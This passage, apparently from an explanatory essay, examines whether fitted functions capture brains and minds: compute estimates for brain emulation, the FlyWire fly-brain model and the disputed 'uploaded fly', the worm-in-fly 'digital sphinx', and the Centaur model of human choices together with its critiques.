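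Each neuron is nonlinear, so this needs an explanation, and the most important one is averaging over space. Suppose that a neuron fires if its total input exceeds 10. Part of the input is a signal shared by all the neurons in a region, and the rest is private to each neuron and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. If the shared signal is 2, the neurons with a private input above 8 fire, which is 20% of them. If it is 4, 40% fire, and if it is 6, 60% do. The average is exactly proportional to the shared signal, even though each neuron either fires or doesn't. A scanner or an electrode on this scale records only such averages, over thousands or millions of cells.

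Averaging over time has a similar effect. The blood takes seconds to respond to neurons that fire within milliseconds, so a scan smooths out sudden jumps in activity. Measurement noise can hide a bend in a curve by scattering the points around it. Short recordings also favour linear models, because a nonlinear model usually has more parameters to estimate and may fit the noise when there are few data. Nozari and colleagues demonstrated all four effects in simulations. Better instruments could reduce the noise and provide more data, but measuring whole regions always involves averaging.

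The result therefore doesn't show that thought is linear. The people in the scanner had no task, but they could certainly have worked out whether a stairway lamp with two switches is on, which no linear map can do. Predicting the next moment is also a fairly easy test. In the electrode recordings, repeating the last measurement already accounted for more than 97% of the variation, because the signal hardly changes between samples, and the linear models improved on that only slightly. Nozari and colleagues did show that a simple description can be the best available one at a coarse scale, which is useful to doctors who want to predict how a treatment will affect a brain region. A machine that had to reproduce what someone was thinking would need the detail that the averages leave out.

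### How much computing the brain's function would take

Universal approximation sets no useful limit on the size of a network, so the practical question is how much computing it would take to copy the brain's work. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith investigated this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He counted in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. He preferred to estimate how many operations per second it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks. He found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible.

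A calculation with round numbers gives the same range:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. If a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ pulses cross a synapse every second.
3. If it takes between 1 and 100 operations to calculate the effect of each pulse, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

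Quanta Magazine reports a rate of four pulses per second, which would make the upper end four times higher. The third step is the most uncertain because it assumes that a pulse has a simple effect. We can replace it with the number of operations needed to run the networks that imitate a pyramidal cell. The deep network uses each of its ten million weights about once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition. That comes to 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ for the brain. For the network with 8,104 numbers, the same calculation gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ for the brain.

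For comparison, Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that AI companies have used in very large numbers, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at low precision. Newer chips are a few times faster.

| Assumption | Operations per second | H100 chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple synapses, middle of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Simple synapses, top of his range | 10¹⁷ | 100 |
| Every neuron costs as much as the 8,104-number network | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1,600 |
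| Every neuron costs as much as the deep network | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 million |

The last row's figure is ten times the 200,000 chips that xAI reported for the computer it used to train Grok 4, and it is almost certainly too high. One reason is that the smaller network does the same job. Another is that about four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and most of those are tiny cells with only a handful of inputs. Counting only the roughly 16 billion neurons of the cortex would reduce the last two rows by a factor of six. However, the simulated cell came from a rat, and human pyramidal cells may be more complicated.

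Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are required. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. The experts he spoke to disagreed partly about the burden of proof. Some wanted evidence before adding detail to simple models that had worked, while others started from the full biology and wanted evidence before leaving any of it out. Chirimuuta's argument that the brain's chemistry matters belongs with the second group. If she is right, even the figure in the last row of the table may be too low for a machine that copies the brain's methods. A machine that did the same tasks in a different way might need fewer operations than any figure in the table.

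Counting operations also leaves out memory, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Storing one 16-bit number for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 200 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the single chip in the first row would need 2,500 times its memory. Carlsmith mentions that when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of a whole brain, storing its connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the connections at every time step.

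It could do so because it followed a recipe for the wiring rather than copying anyone's brain. No known short recipe can regenerate the connections of an actual brain, so engineers who wanted to reproduce those connections would have to measure them.

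## Whether a copied wiring diagram reproduces an animal's behaviour

Researchers have complete maps of the neurons and synapses in a nervous system, called connectomes, for only a few small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, has had one since 1986. An adult fruit fly has well over 100,000 neurons in its brain alone, and the FlyWire project finished mapping them in 2024. The fly is also a good test case because biologists can use light to switch many of its neuron types on and off. If a brain's connections determine the function it computes, a computer simulation of the fly's connectome should respond as a fly does.

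### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a working model with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron is the simple kind of unit that sums, forgets and fires. With voltages in millivolts and time in milliseconds, its rule is

dg/dt = −g/5

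dv/dt = (g − (v + 52))/20

Here v is the neuron's voltage, which rests at −52, and g is its recent input. When another neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 for each synapse between the two if the sender is excitatory, or falls by that amount if it is inhibitory. The neuron fires when v reaches −45, then returns to −52 and pauses for 2.2 milliseconds. A pulse across 100 excitatory synapses raises g by 27.5, but g fades so quickly that v only climbs to about −47.7 before falling back. Two such pulses at once make the neuron fire.

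We can write the synapse counts as a matrix with 127,400 rows and columns, or about 16 billion entries, nearly all of them zero. Multiplying this matrix by a list of the neurons that have just fired gives the new input to every neuron. The firing threshold makes the model nonlinear. The model is therefore a recurrent network whose weights come from anatomy instead of training.

The connectome gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. Shiu and colleagues inferred which synapses excite and which inhibit from predictions of each neuron's chemical messenger, and took the voltages and time constants from earlier work on flies. They adjusted only the 0.275, choosing it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive the motor neuron MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis,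 the tube a fly eats with.

The model leaves out direct electrical connections between cells, slow chemical signals such as neuropeptides, and the shapes of neurons, which matter a good deal in the rat cell from the previous section. It also does not include hunger or learning, and every neuron in it stays silent until input arrives.

### What the reported accuracy counts

With the real wiring, sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 versions. The comparison favours the real wiring a little, because they had set the adjustable number to make this response strong. They did not tune it for the tests on other neurons.

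In the largest test, they predicted which of 106 neuron types would lift the proboscis, then activated each type with light in live flies.

| Model's prediction | Flies lifted the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Movement (11 types) | 10 | 1 |
| No movement (95 types) | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types (95%), but always predicting "no movement" would have been correct for 92 (87%). Its results for movement are more impressive. It predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of those were among the 14 that cause movement.

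Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% without the large screen. The predictions concern particular neurons, such as whether one responds to water or whether silencing it makes flies less likely to extend the proboscis, so these percentages don't measure how well the model reproduces a fly's behaviour over a minute or a day.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, except when the fly tasted strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both parts. Biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to food with a little salt. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect to the same cell through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings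 from live flies confirmed this. Based on the synapse counts alone, both groups would be expected to activate it.

However, the prediction about Ir94e depends on an assumption that cannot be checked from the wiring diagram. The chemical messenger glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, but the model treats it as always inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory instead, the Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding. The model's mistakes also suggest that it leaves out relevant biology. It failed to predict that activating Phantom, an inhibitory cell type, lifts the proboscis. This may be because Phantom works by silencing another inhibitory cell, and every neuron in the model starts silent. The model also got the role of another cell type, Usnea, wrong, and a follow-up experiment suggested that Usnea relies on neuropeptides.

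A connectome with simple neurons is enough to predict much of how a fly's brain turns a taste into a movement, but it doesn't determine everything the brain does. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings from *C. elegans* in which the wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spread, even though the worm's diagram is much smaller and older than the fly's.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards pieces of banana, stops to clean itself, and eats. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, by the company's chief executive (Andregg, 2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

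Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), posted two days later, is more modest and describes the work as an integration of existing models. The brain is the 2024 model. Signals from the eyes come from a separate model of the fly's visual system by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and a shape based on an X-ray scan of a real fly, and it moves in a physics simulator.

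The brain model and the virtual body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The program activates taste neurons when the body touches food and touch neurons when virtual dust settles on the antennae. It then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two control turning, another controls forward speed, and MN9 controls feeding. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body.

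The brain model sends a command such as "forward" to a controller that engineers had already trained to imitate walking flies, and the controller works out how to move the legs. The FlyWire map doesn't include the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, where much of this work happens in a real fly. Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

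Neuroscientists objected mainly because the video presents what the body does as the work of the brain. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that a body with built-in walking can make almost any signal look like behaviour. The fly also meets only one task at a time in the simulated world, which makes the right choice easy. The visual activity on screen hardly affects what the fly does, and the company itself calls this activity somewhat "decorative".

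The accuracy figure also caused confusion. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), the Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates complained that Eon had not explained its 91% accuracy figure. Shiu and colleagues reported the same percentage for their 164 predictions. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, in a post that Human Progress quotes, said the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, which matches the result of the screen of 106 neuron types. If the figures come from tests of that model, they describe a brain model without a body, and nobody has measured how closely the fly in the video behaves like a real one.

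Nor did the company show that the wiring mattered to the result. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Srinivas Turaga, who studies fly brains at the Janelia research campus, as saying that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. (The Transmitter reports that Eon joined the parts with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Eon's own post mentions only hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation.)

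Andregg stood by the word "uploaded" when The Verge put these criticisms to him, but said that uploading comes in levels and that the fly "isn't a perfect replica". Shiu told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon's technical post rightly says the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. The feeding response has real support, because the brain model's own motor neuron triggers it and the 2024 experiments tested that circuit, but we learn very little about the connectome from the walking.

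According to Wright, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, the company expects to simulate a mouse's connectome within two years, although nobody has yet mapped one and it would include about 70 million neurons.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington group posted a deliberately absurd version of the same idea. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly. The worm has no legs, and a fly has more leg motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total.

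The fly's body has 148 sensors that report the positions and movements of its joints and body. Brunton and colleagues mixed these signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, without regard to what those neurons detect in a worm. Activity then spread through the worm's fixed wiring. A second network, the decoder, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs. Reinforcement learning adjusted only the decoder's weights, until the legs moved like those of real flies in recordings.

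The result walked very realistically. Trigonometry shows why this is possible. Suppose one worm neuron's activity follows sin t and another's follows cos t. Weighted sums of the two can produce a wave with any timing. For example, −0.5 sin t + 0.87 cos t is the first wave shifted a third of a cycle earlier. A walking fly typically swings three legs together and the other three half a cycle later, so if sin t drives the first three, −sin t can drive the rest. Real joints follow more complicated curves, but the decoder's nonlinearities can help produce them. The decoder needs only varied, rhythmic signals, even if the wiring that produces them is wrong.

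Realistic walking is therefore not evidence that the brain model behind it is right. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about worms or flies from their model, and that a randomly connected network would have done just as well.

The journal eLife published three reviews alongside *The digital sphinx* in August 2026. The reviewers agreed with the paper's warning but had reservations about its evidence. The first asked Brunton and colleagues to run the random network, which they had not done, or to shuffle the worm's connections. The second and third doubted that the model was quite as meaningless as Brunton and colleagues claimed. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their wiring may contain circuits that generate rhythms, and the decoder could have adapted a real worm rhythm to a fly's legs. Brunton and colleagues report that the worm neurons' activity was rhythmic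 because the stepping legs kept sending them rhythmic signals, which makes this explanation less likely, but running the random network would be a better test.

The third reviewer also suspected that behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight, would be harder to reproduce this way. The first reviewer made the related point that copying a short stretch of movement may be a simple task, however lifelike the result looks. Both points limit what we can infer about flexible networks in general, but a realistic walk still doesn't show that a brain model is correct.

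### What wrong wiring means for the two claims

Wrong wiring usually failed in the 2024 model but succeeded in the sphinx, because more of the sphinx could be adjusted to compensate. Shiu and colleagues adjusted one number for the whole brain and read the result from a particular motor neuron. The sphinx had an entire trained network between the brain and the legs, so its success depended much less on the brain.

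If a trained component can work around a connectome, including the connectome in a model does not show that the model produces behaviour the way the animal does. This weakens the claim that a function which reproduces an animal's behaviour also explains how the animal produces it. The same problem applies to networks fitted to human data, which contain no human wiring.

The sphinx mildly supports the approximation claim. If a flexible function can produce a fly's walk from a worm's wiring, engineers who only want the walk don't need the fly's wiring, and may not need any wiring diagram. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks, flies and steers by sight, controlled by an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies. But a fly also courts, learns and looks for food when hungry, and nobody has shown that a network trained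 this way can do all of that, so the evidence covers only a small part of the fly's input-output function.

### What a fair test of an emulation would require

An emulation is a simulation that reproduces a brain's causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Carboncopies Foundation therefore argues that an emulation should be judged by how closely it matches the animal, not by how well it performs a task. By this test, a robot that reaches food faster than the fly it copies is a worse emulation, even though it performs the task better.

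First, the body must not produce behaviour that the brain produces in the animal. Its sensors and muscles should connect to the same neurons as they do in the animal, and any connection the anatomy doesn't specify should be modelled with as few trainable parts as possible. Researchers should then give random and shuffled networks the same body and training. If those networks do equally well, the result can't be attributed to the connectome.

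The model's internal activity also has to match recordings that its builders did not use to fit it. Lappalainen and colleagues came close to this for part of the fly's brain. They kept the wiring of the visual system fixed, trained the 734 remaining parameters to detect motion in videos, and found that the simulated neurons responded much as real ones do. The Carboncopies Foundation proposes a similar check on the fly's internal compass, a group of neurons whose activity tracks the direction the fly is facing.

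The third eLife reviewer asked how researchers could have discovered that the sphinx model was useless if they had not known it from the start. The best way is probably to intervene, for example by silencing the same neuron in the model and in living animals and comparing what changes, as Shiu and colleagues did. Researchers could not run this test on the sphinx, because its neurons have no counterparts in a fly. A full emulation would also have to change its behaviour when hungry and learn from experience, and a copy of one individual would need that individual's memories.

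These tests can show when something important is missing, as the errors about Phantom and Usnea did, but researchers can't use them to determine in advance how much detail to measure. The first reviewer considers that question a deep unsolved problem.

Better maps will make the tests easier to run. In 2026 Janelia and Google released a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The map includes the nerve cord, so researchers can try to replace the pre-trained walking controllers with the fly's own circuits. Hobbyists immediately connected the map to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of these demonstrations don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one, in which a virtual fly slices blocks in time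 to music, said it had been trained too heavily on a single track and couldn't play the others.

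## Whether functions fitted to human choices capture human thinking

Researchers can also ignore the brain's wiring and fit a function directly to what people do. The most direct attempt so far is *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), which describes Centaur, a single network trained to predict people's choices in 160 psychological experiments.

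### One network for 160 experiments

Centaur was trained on 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. In some experiments, people chose between slot machines with unknown payouts, or between three points for certain and an 80% chance of four. In others, they remembered digits or picked the odd one out of three words. The team rewrote each person's session as plain text, with the instructions first and then what the person saw, chose and won on every trial. Given the text up to a particular choice, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible answer, so its prediction can draw on everything the person has done so far in the session.

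Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and left those weights unchanged. Next to each matrix W in the network's layers they added two small matrices, A and B, so that a step that used to compute Wx now computes

Wx + αBAx

The fixed number α sets the strength of the addition. A typical x in this model has 8,192 numbers, which A reduces to eight and B expands to 8,192 again. A full 8,192-by-8,192 matrix has 67 million entries, while A and B together have 131,072. The added linear maps across the whole network contain everything Centaur learned from the experiments. They have about 100 million weights, 0.15% of the original number, and training them took about five days on a single chip.

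### What the scores mean

The measure of success is the negative log-likelihood. For each choice, we take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person actually did, and drop the minus sign. The score is the average of these values, and lower is better. If a model gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two choices, its score is the average of 0.105 and 0.916, or 0.51. Raising e to the power of −0.51 gives 0.6, the typical probability the model gave to the choices made. Tossing a coin between two options scores 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

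For people whose data it had not seen, Centaur scored 0.44, which means it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the option the person chose. Models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment scored 0.56, or 57%. Llama without the added weights scored 0.58, or 56%, so an ordinary language model was nearly as good as the psychologists' models. These percentages are not success rates, because a model that assigned 64% to the chosen option every time would have predicted every choice correctly.

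The gain of seven percentage points compounds with each choice, so Centaur assigns a person's actual sequence of 100 choices more than 100,000 times the probability that the specialised models do. It also beat them in all but one experiment.

The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because it could adjust to each person by reading their earlier choices, whereas each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) also objects that the team left out models built with cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, which aim to simulate the mechanisms of thought as a whole.

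### New stories, tasks and subjects

A model fitted to familiar experiments might fail on unfamiliar ones, so the team ran three more tests of Centaur. The first used the two-step task, in which a person makes a choice that usually leads to one of two places, then a second choice that may bring a reward. The training data presented this task as a story about spaceships, and the test changed it to a story about magic carpets. The second test used three slot machines, whereas the training data contained only experiments with two machines or more than three. The third used logic problems based on a law school admission test, a subject the team had deliberately kept out of the training data.

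| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| New cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| New task structure | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| New subject | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

Scores in different rows cannot be compared, because the experiments offer different numbers of answers. With three slot machines, for example, random guessing scores 33%. The specialised model barely beat that, partly because its parameters came from an experiment with two machines. In six more experiments of new kinds, Centaur again did better than Llama, though in one the difference could be due to chance.

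Centaur therefore passes a test that the baker's curve failed, at least for short tasks that fit into text and allow only a few answers. (Van Rooij and colleagues could accept this, since their theorem allows for success in simple situations.)

Simulating a participant throughout an experiment is harder than predicting a real person's next choice, because the model no longer sees what the person actually chose after each mistake. When Centaur played a slot-machine task on its own, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. On the two-step task, some of its simulated participants planned ahead, some repeated whatever had just paid off, and some did both, the same mix seen in people. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Musslick et al., 2025) found that the behaviour Centaur generates differs systematically from human data, and concluded that it can't yet replace human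 participants.

### How much comes from earlier choices

People are not perfectly consistent, so even an ideal model can't predict their choices perfectly. Researchers call the best score it could reach the noise ceiling. Binz and colleagues estimated this ceiling for two experiments in which the questions don't depend on each other, one about gambles and one about smaller rewards now or larger ones later. Centaur scored substantially above the ceiling. This is possible because the usual estimate treats every answer as independent, while Centaur is also given the person's previous answers and can pick up patterns such as a habit of avoiding risk. When the team made it predict each answer without the others, it did only as well as the specialised models and reached about half of the ceiling.

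Much of Centaur's advantage seems to come from the record of earlier choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested this by changing the text for the four tasks that Centaur fits best. When they deleted the instructions or replaced them with a command to always answer J, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the choices, leaving a string of letters, Centaur still won on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

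The instruction to answer J is an ambiguous test, because the text after it shows a participant who keeps pressing other keys, and ignoring the instruction is the right way to predict that participant. Centaur also did significantly better with the true instructions in every comparison, so it uses them to some extent. The bare strings of letters are stronger evidence, because a model that isn't told what the task is can outdo specialised models only if the sequence of letters reveals a lot, for example through a tendency to repeat or alternate. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, reached a similar conclusion, and found that Centaur falls behind the specialised models on some tasks when it isn't given earlier choices.

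People do have such habits, and a model that uses them is predicting real behaviour, which is all the approximation claim requires. But it may fail wherever the content of a task matters more than habit. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this. The paper tests Centaur on nine studies of how people understand computer code, which is far from anything in Centaur's training data. Compared with Llama, Centaur matched people's answers better, depended less on earlier answers and gained more from information about the task. The paper doesn't compare Centaur with specialised models, so the doubt about those remains.

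### Superhuman participants

Ordinary trials may be too easy a test of whether a model captures human thinking. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that Bowers and colleagues found Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and that they could prompt it to react within one millisecond, far faster than any person.

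Centaur's training data included a test of memory for digits, so it had examples of how well people recall lists of ordinary length. But a transformer can still use any digit that remains in its input, and training on those examples evidently didn't lead Centaur to predict that people would forget most of a very long list. Reaction times pose a similar problem. For Centaur, as Orr and colleagues point out, a reaction time is just the next piece of text to predict, and nothing in the model takes longer when a decision is difficult.

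In these cases Centaur fails to approximate people, because no person responds like this. The failures don't show a lack of capability, since remembering 256 digits is better than remembering seven. A psychologist who wanted to use Centaur in place of volunteers would have reason to fix them, but an engineer who wanted a capable machine would not.

Orr and colleagues also question the comparison with people, because participants in the original experiments often saw coloured shapes or moving letters, while Centaur reads a written account of them. Nobody has tested whether people behave the same way when given the written versions. Byrnes's worry about frozen weights also applies to Centaur, since its weights stay fixed during an experiment.

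### Prediction and explanation

The claim that Centaur explains human thinking is weaker. Orr and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a model of "behavior sans cognition", because it doesn't propose any mechanism of thought. A theory of memory has to rule some things out. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, for instance, but a network like Centaur could learn that pattern if the data contained it. If Centaur's predictions had failed, researchers would not have known which idea about the mind to give up. Orr and colleagues make this point in their title, *Not Even Wrong*, a phrase borrowed from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

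They add that Llama has 7,000 times as many parameters as there are choices in the data. But training adjusted only about ten parameters per choice, and the tests used people whose choices were not in the training data, so simple memorisation can't account for the scores.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, try to measure the gap between behaving like a person and working like one. Their framework gives a system a plausibility score from 0 to 1. Half of it depends on whether the system has the mechanisms that psychological theories attribute to people, a quarter on its range of abilities, and a quarter on how well its performance matches theirs. For the two-step task, Centaur gets 0.17 for mechanisms, 0.37 for range and 0.96 for performance:

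0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 ≈ 0.42

The score for mechanisms is low for three reasons. Centaur doesn't update its weights after each reward. It has no explicit step that multiplies the chance of reaching a place by the value of being there. Its memory, unlike human working memory, isn't limited to three or four items.

Da Pelo and colleagues report that the total ranges from 0.32 to 0.51 depending on the weights they choose. A more serious weakness is that they judge the multiplication step from the network's general design, without examining what training produced inside it. The work on symbolic mechanisms in Llama 3, described earlier, found something like variables that no engineer had put there. The same kind of search might or might not find a planning mechanism in Centaur.

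Their second argument is that other models do nearly as well as Centaur. They gave five general-purpose language models an example of the two-step task's reward scheme but no training on human choices. These models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, where lower is better, compared with 0.51 for Centaur on the magic-carpet version. The comparison is rough, because the team had to estimate probabilities by asking each question 150 times. When the team withheld the current trial's rewards from two of the models, their scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about as bad as tossing a coin. Still, if models with different training can fit the same choices, a good fit is weak evidence about mechanism. The approximation claim, however, gains a little support if several networks can fit those choices.

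Binz and colleagues propose using Centaur as a guide to simpler models, rather than treating its weights as a finished theory. They illustrate this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing the ratings of four experts, ordered from most to least reliable. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating only to break a tie. This rule predicted choices better than three older ones, but not as well as Centaur.

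The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In one, the experts' ratings were 1, 0, 0, 1 for product A and 0, 1, 1, 1 for product B. The count favours B by three to two, but the participant chose A, which the best expert preferred. This suggested that people combine counting the ratings with following the best expert. The improved rule scores each product by a weighted average of the plain count and a sum in which the experts' ratings are worth 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. That sum is 1.125 for A and 0.875 for B, so A scores higher overall if the sum has more than 80% of the weight.

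The final rule fitted as well as Centaur with only two adjustable numbers per person. On a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, it scored 71.7, Centaur 72.5 and DeepSeek-R1's rule 181.7. Bowers and colleagues are right that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. But researchers can use a good predictor to see how much of people's behaviour is left to explain, and where to look. The evidence for this is one small experiment, plus later work by Binz's group that Lehmen and colleagues cite.

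### Predicting brain recordings

If a network worked as a brain does, we would expect its internal activity to resemble the brain's. Researchers usually test this with another linear map. While a person reads a sentence or makes a choice, they record the activity b of a brain region, and give the same text to the network to obtain its internal activations h₁, h₂ and so on. They then look for weights that make

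b ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ

as accurate as possible on part of the data, and check the predictions on the rest. This is linear regression. A good prediction means that the activations contain information about the region's activity, but not that the two systems do the same calculation.

Binz and colleagues applied this method to scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, with separate weights for each person and region. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than Llama's. The predictions were best for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press the buttons. As the team acknowledges, Centaur's skill at predicting choices may explain this. When people read sentences in the scanner instead, Centaur's correlation was only 0.007 higher than Llama's, and the difference was not statistically significant in any single layer.

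Language models had reached much higher scores before. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with recordings of brain activity from people reading or hearing sentences. On one set of scans, the best model predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the data. Even networks with random weights did surprisingly well, which seemed to suggest that the transformer's design is brain-like.

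In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues found simpler explanations in the same data. Earlier studies had divided the sentences into training and test sets at random, so neighbouring sentences were often split between the two. Brain scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading, and a feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted the scans better than the language models did.

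When the team kept neighbouring sentences together, the networks with random weights explained nothing beyond what a sentence's length and position in the passage already explained. For trained models, length, position and a fixed vector for each word accounted for most of the score, leaving little for anything that depends on context, such as how the words of a sentence fit together. Carina Kauf and colleagues reached a compatible result in 2024, finding that the similarity in their tests depended mainly on the meanings of the content words and much less on word order.

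The scores are still partly valid. Also in 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to choose new sentences that it predicted would strongly increase or reduce activity in the brain's language areas, and scans of new participants confirmed the predictions. This tests the model by intervening, as silencing a neuron in a fly does, which is more convincing than finding a correlation in old data. But the experiment measured only how strongly these areas respond, so it doesn't show how they work out what a sentence means.

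Da Pelo and colleagues argue that even high similarity is easy to obtain. They showed language models without special training an example of activity in 14 brain regions and asked them to write down such a pattern for every choice in the two-step task. They report that the resulting patterns can be highly similar to the human scans. Some regions are usually more active than others, so a model can get much of the pattern right without having anything like a brain's mechanisms. A fitted regression can also make two different systems look alike, as the trained decoder did in the digital sphinx.

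### How predictable people are

In a 1994 study, John Hey and Chris Orme asked 80 people to choose between 100 pairs of gambles, then asked the same questions again a few days later. About a quarter of the answers changed. A model given only the question and the person's general tastes could not predict all these answers, but its highest possible accuracy can be calculated with simple algebra.

Suppose that someone picks the first gamble of a pair with probability p, independently each time. The two answers agree with probability

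p² + (1 − p)²

A person's two answers to the same question will agree 75% of the time if the probability p of choosing the first option is about 0.85 or 0.15. A model that used the exact value of p would predict the answer correctly 85% of the time, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.42. Agreement is also 75% if the person is certain about half the questions and picks at random between two options on the rest. In that case, the highest possible accuracy is 75%, and the lowest possible negative log-likelihood is 0.35. For any other mixture of certain and uncertain questions that gives 75% agreement, the highest possible accuracy is between 75% and 85%.

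Centaur's 0.44 comes from other experiments, so these figures can't tell us how close it is to the best possible score. They do show that a score well above zero may reflect people's inconsistency as much as a model's shortcomings. Some of that inconsistency has causes, such as tiredness or the previous question, that a model could use to improve its predictions if it had data on them. The best possible score therefore depends on what information the model has.

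A perfect imitation of the person in this example would also have to be inconsistent. If it chose each gamble with the same probabilities as she does, it would agree with her 75% of the time, exactly as often as she agrees with herself. The thought experiment about replacing neurons required this standard.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues applied a similar standard in 2024. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer questions from a large social survey as each person would. The model matched people's answers about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as they were. A model can therefore predict much of what someone will say in a survey from an interview, but people's inconsistency doesn't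 explain all of its errors.

Predictions about people's lives have been much worse. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children and their families to predict outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. An eviction depends on landlords and employers as well as on the family, so even a perfect model of everyone in the household might have failed to predict it.

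## What follows for machine intelligence

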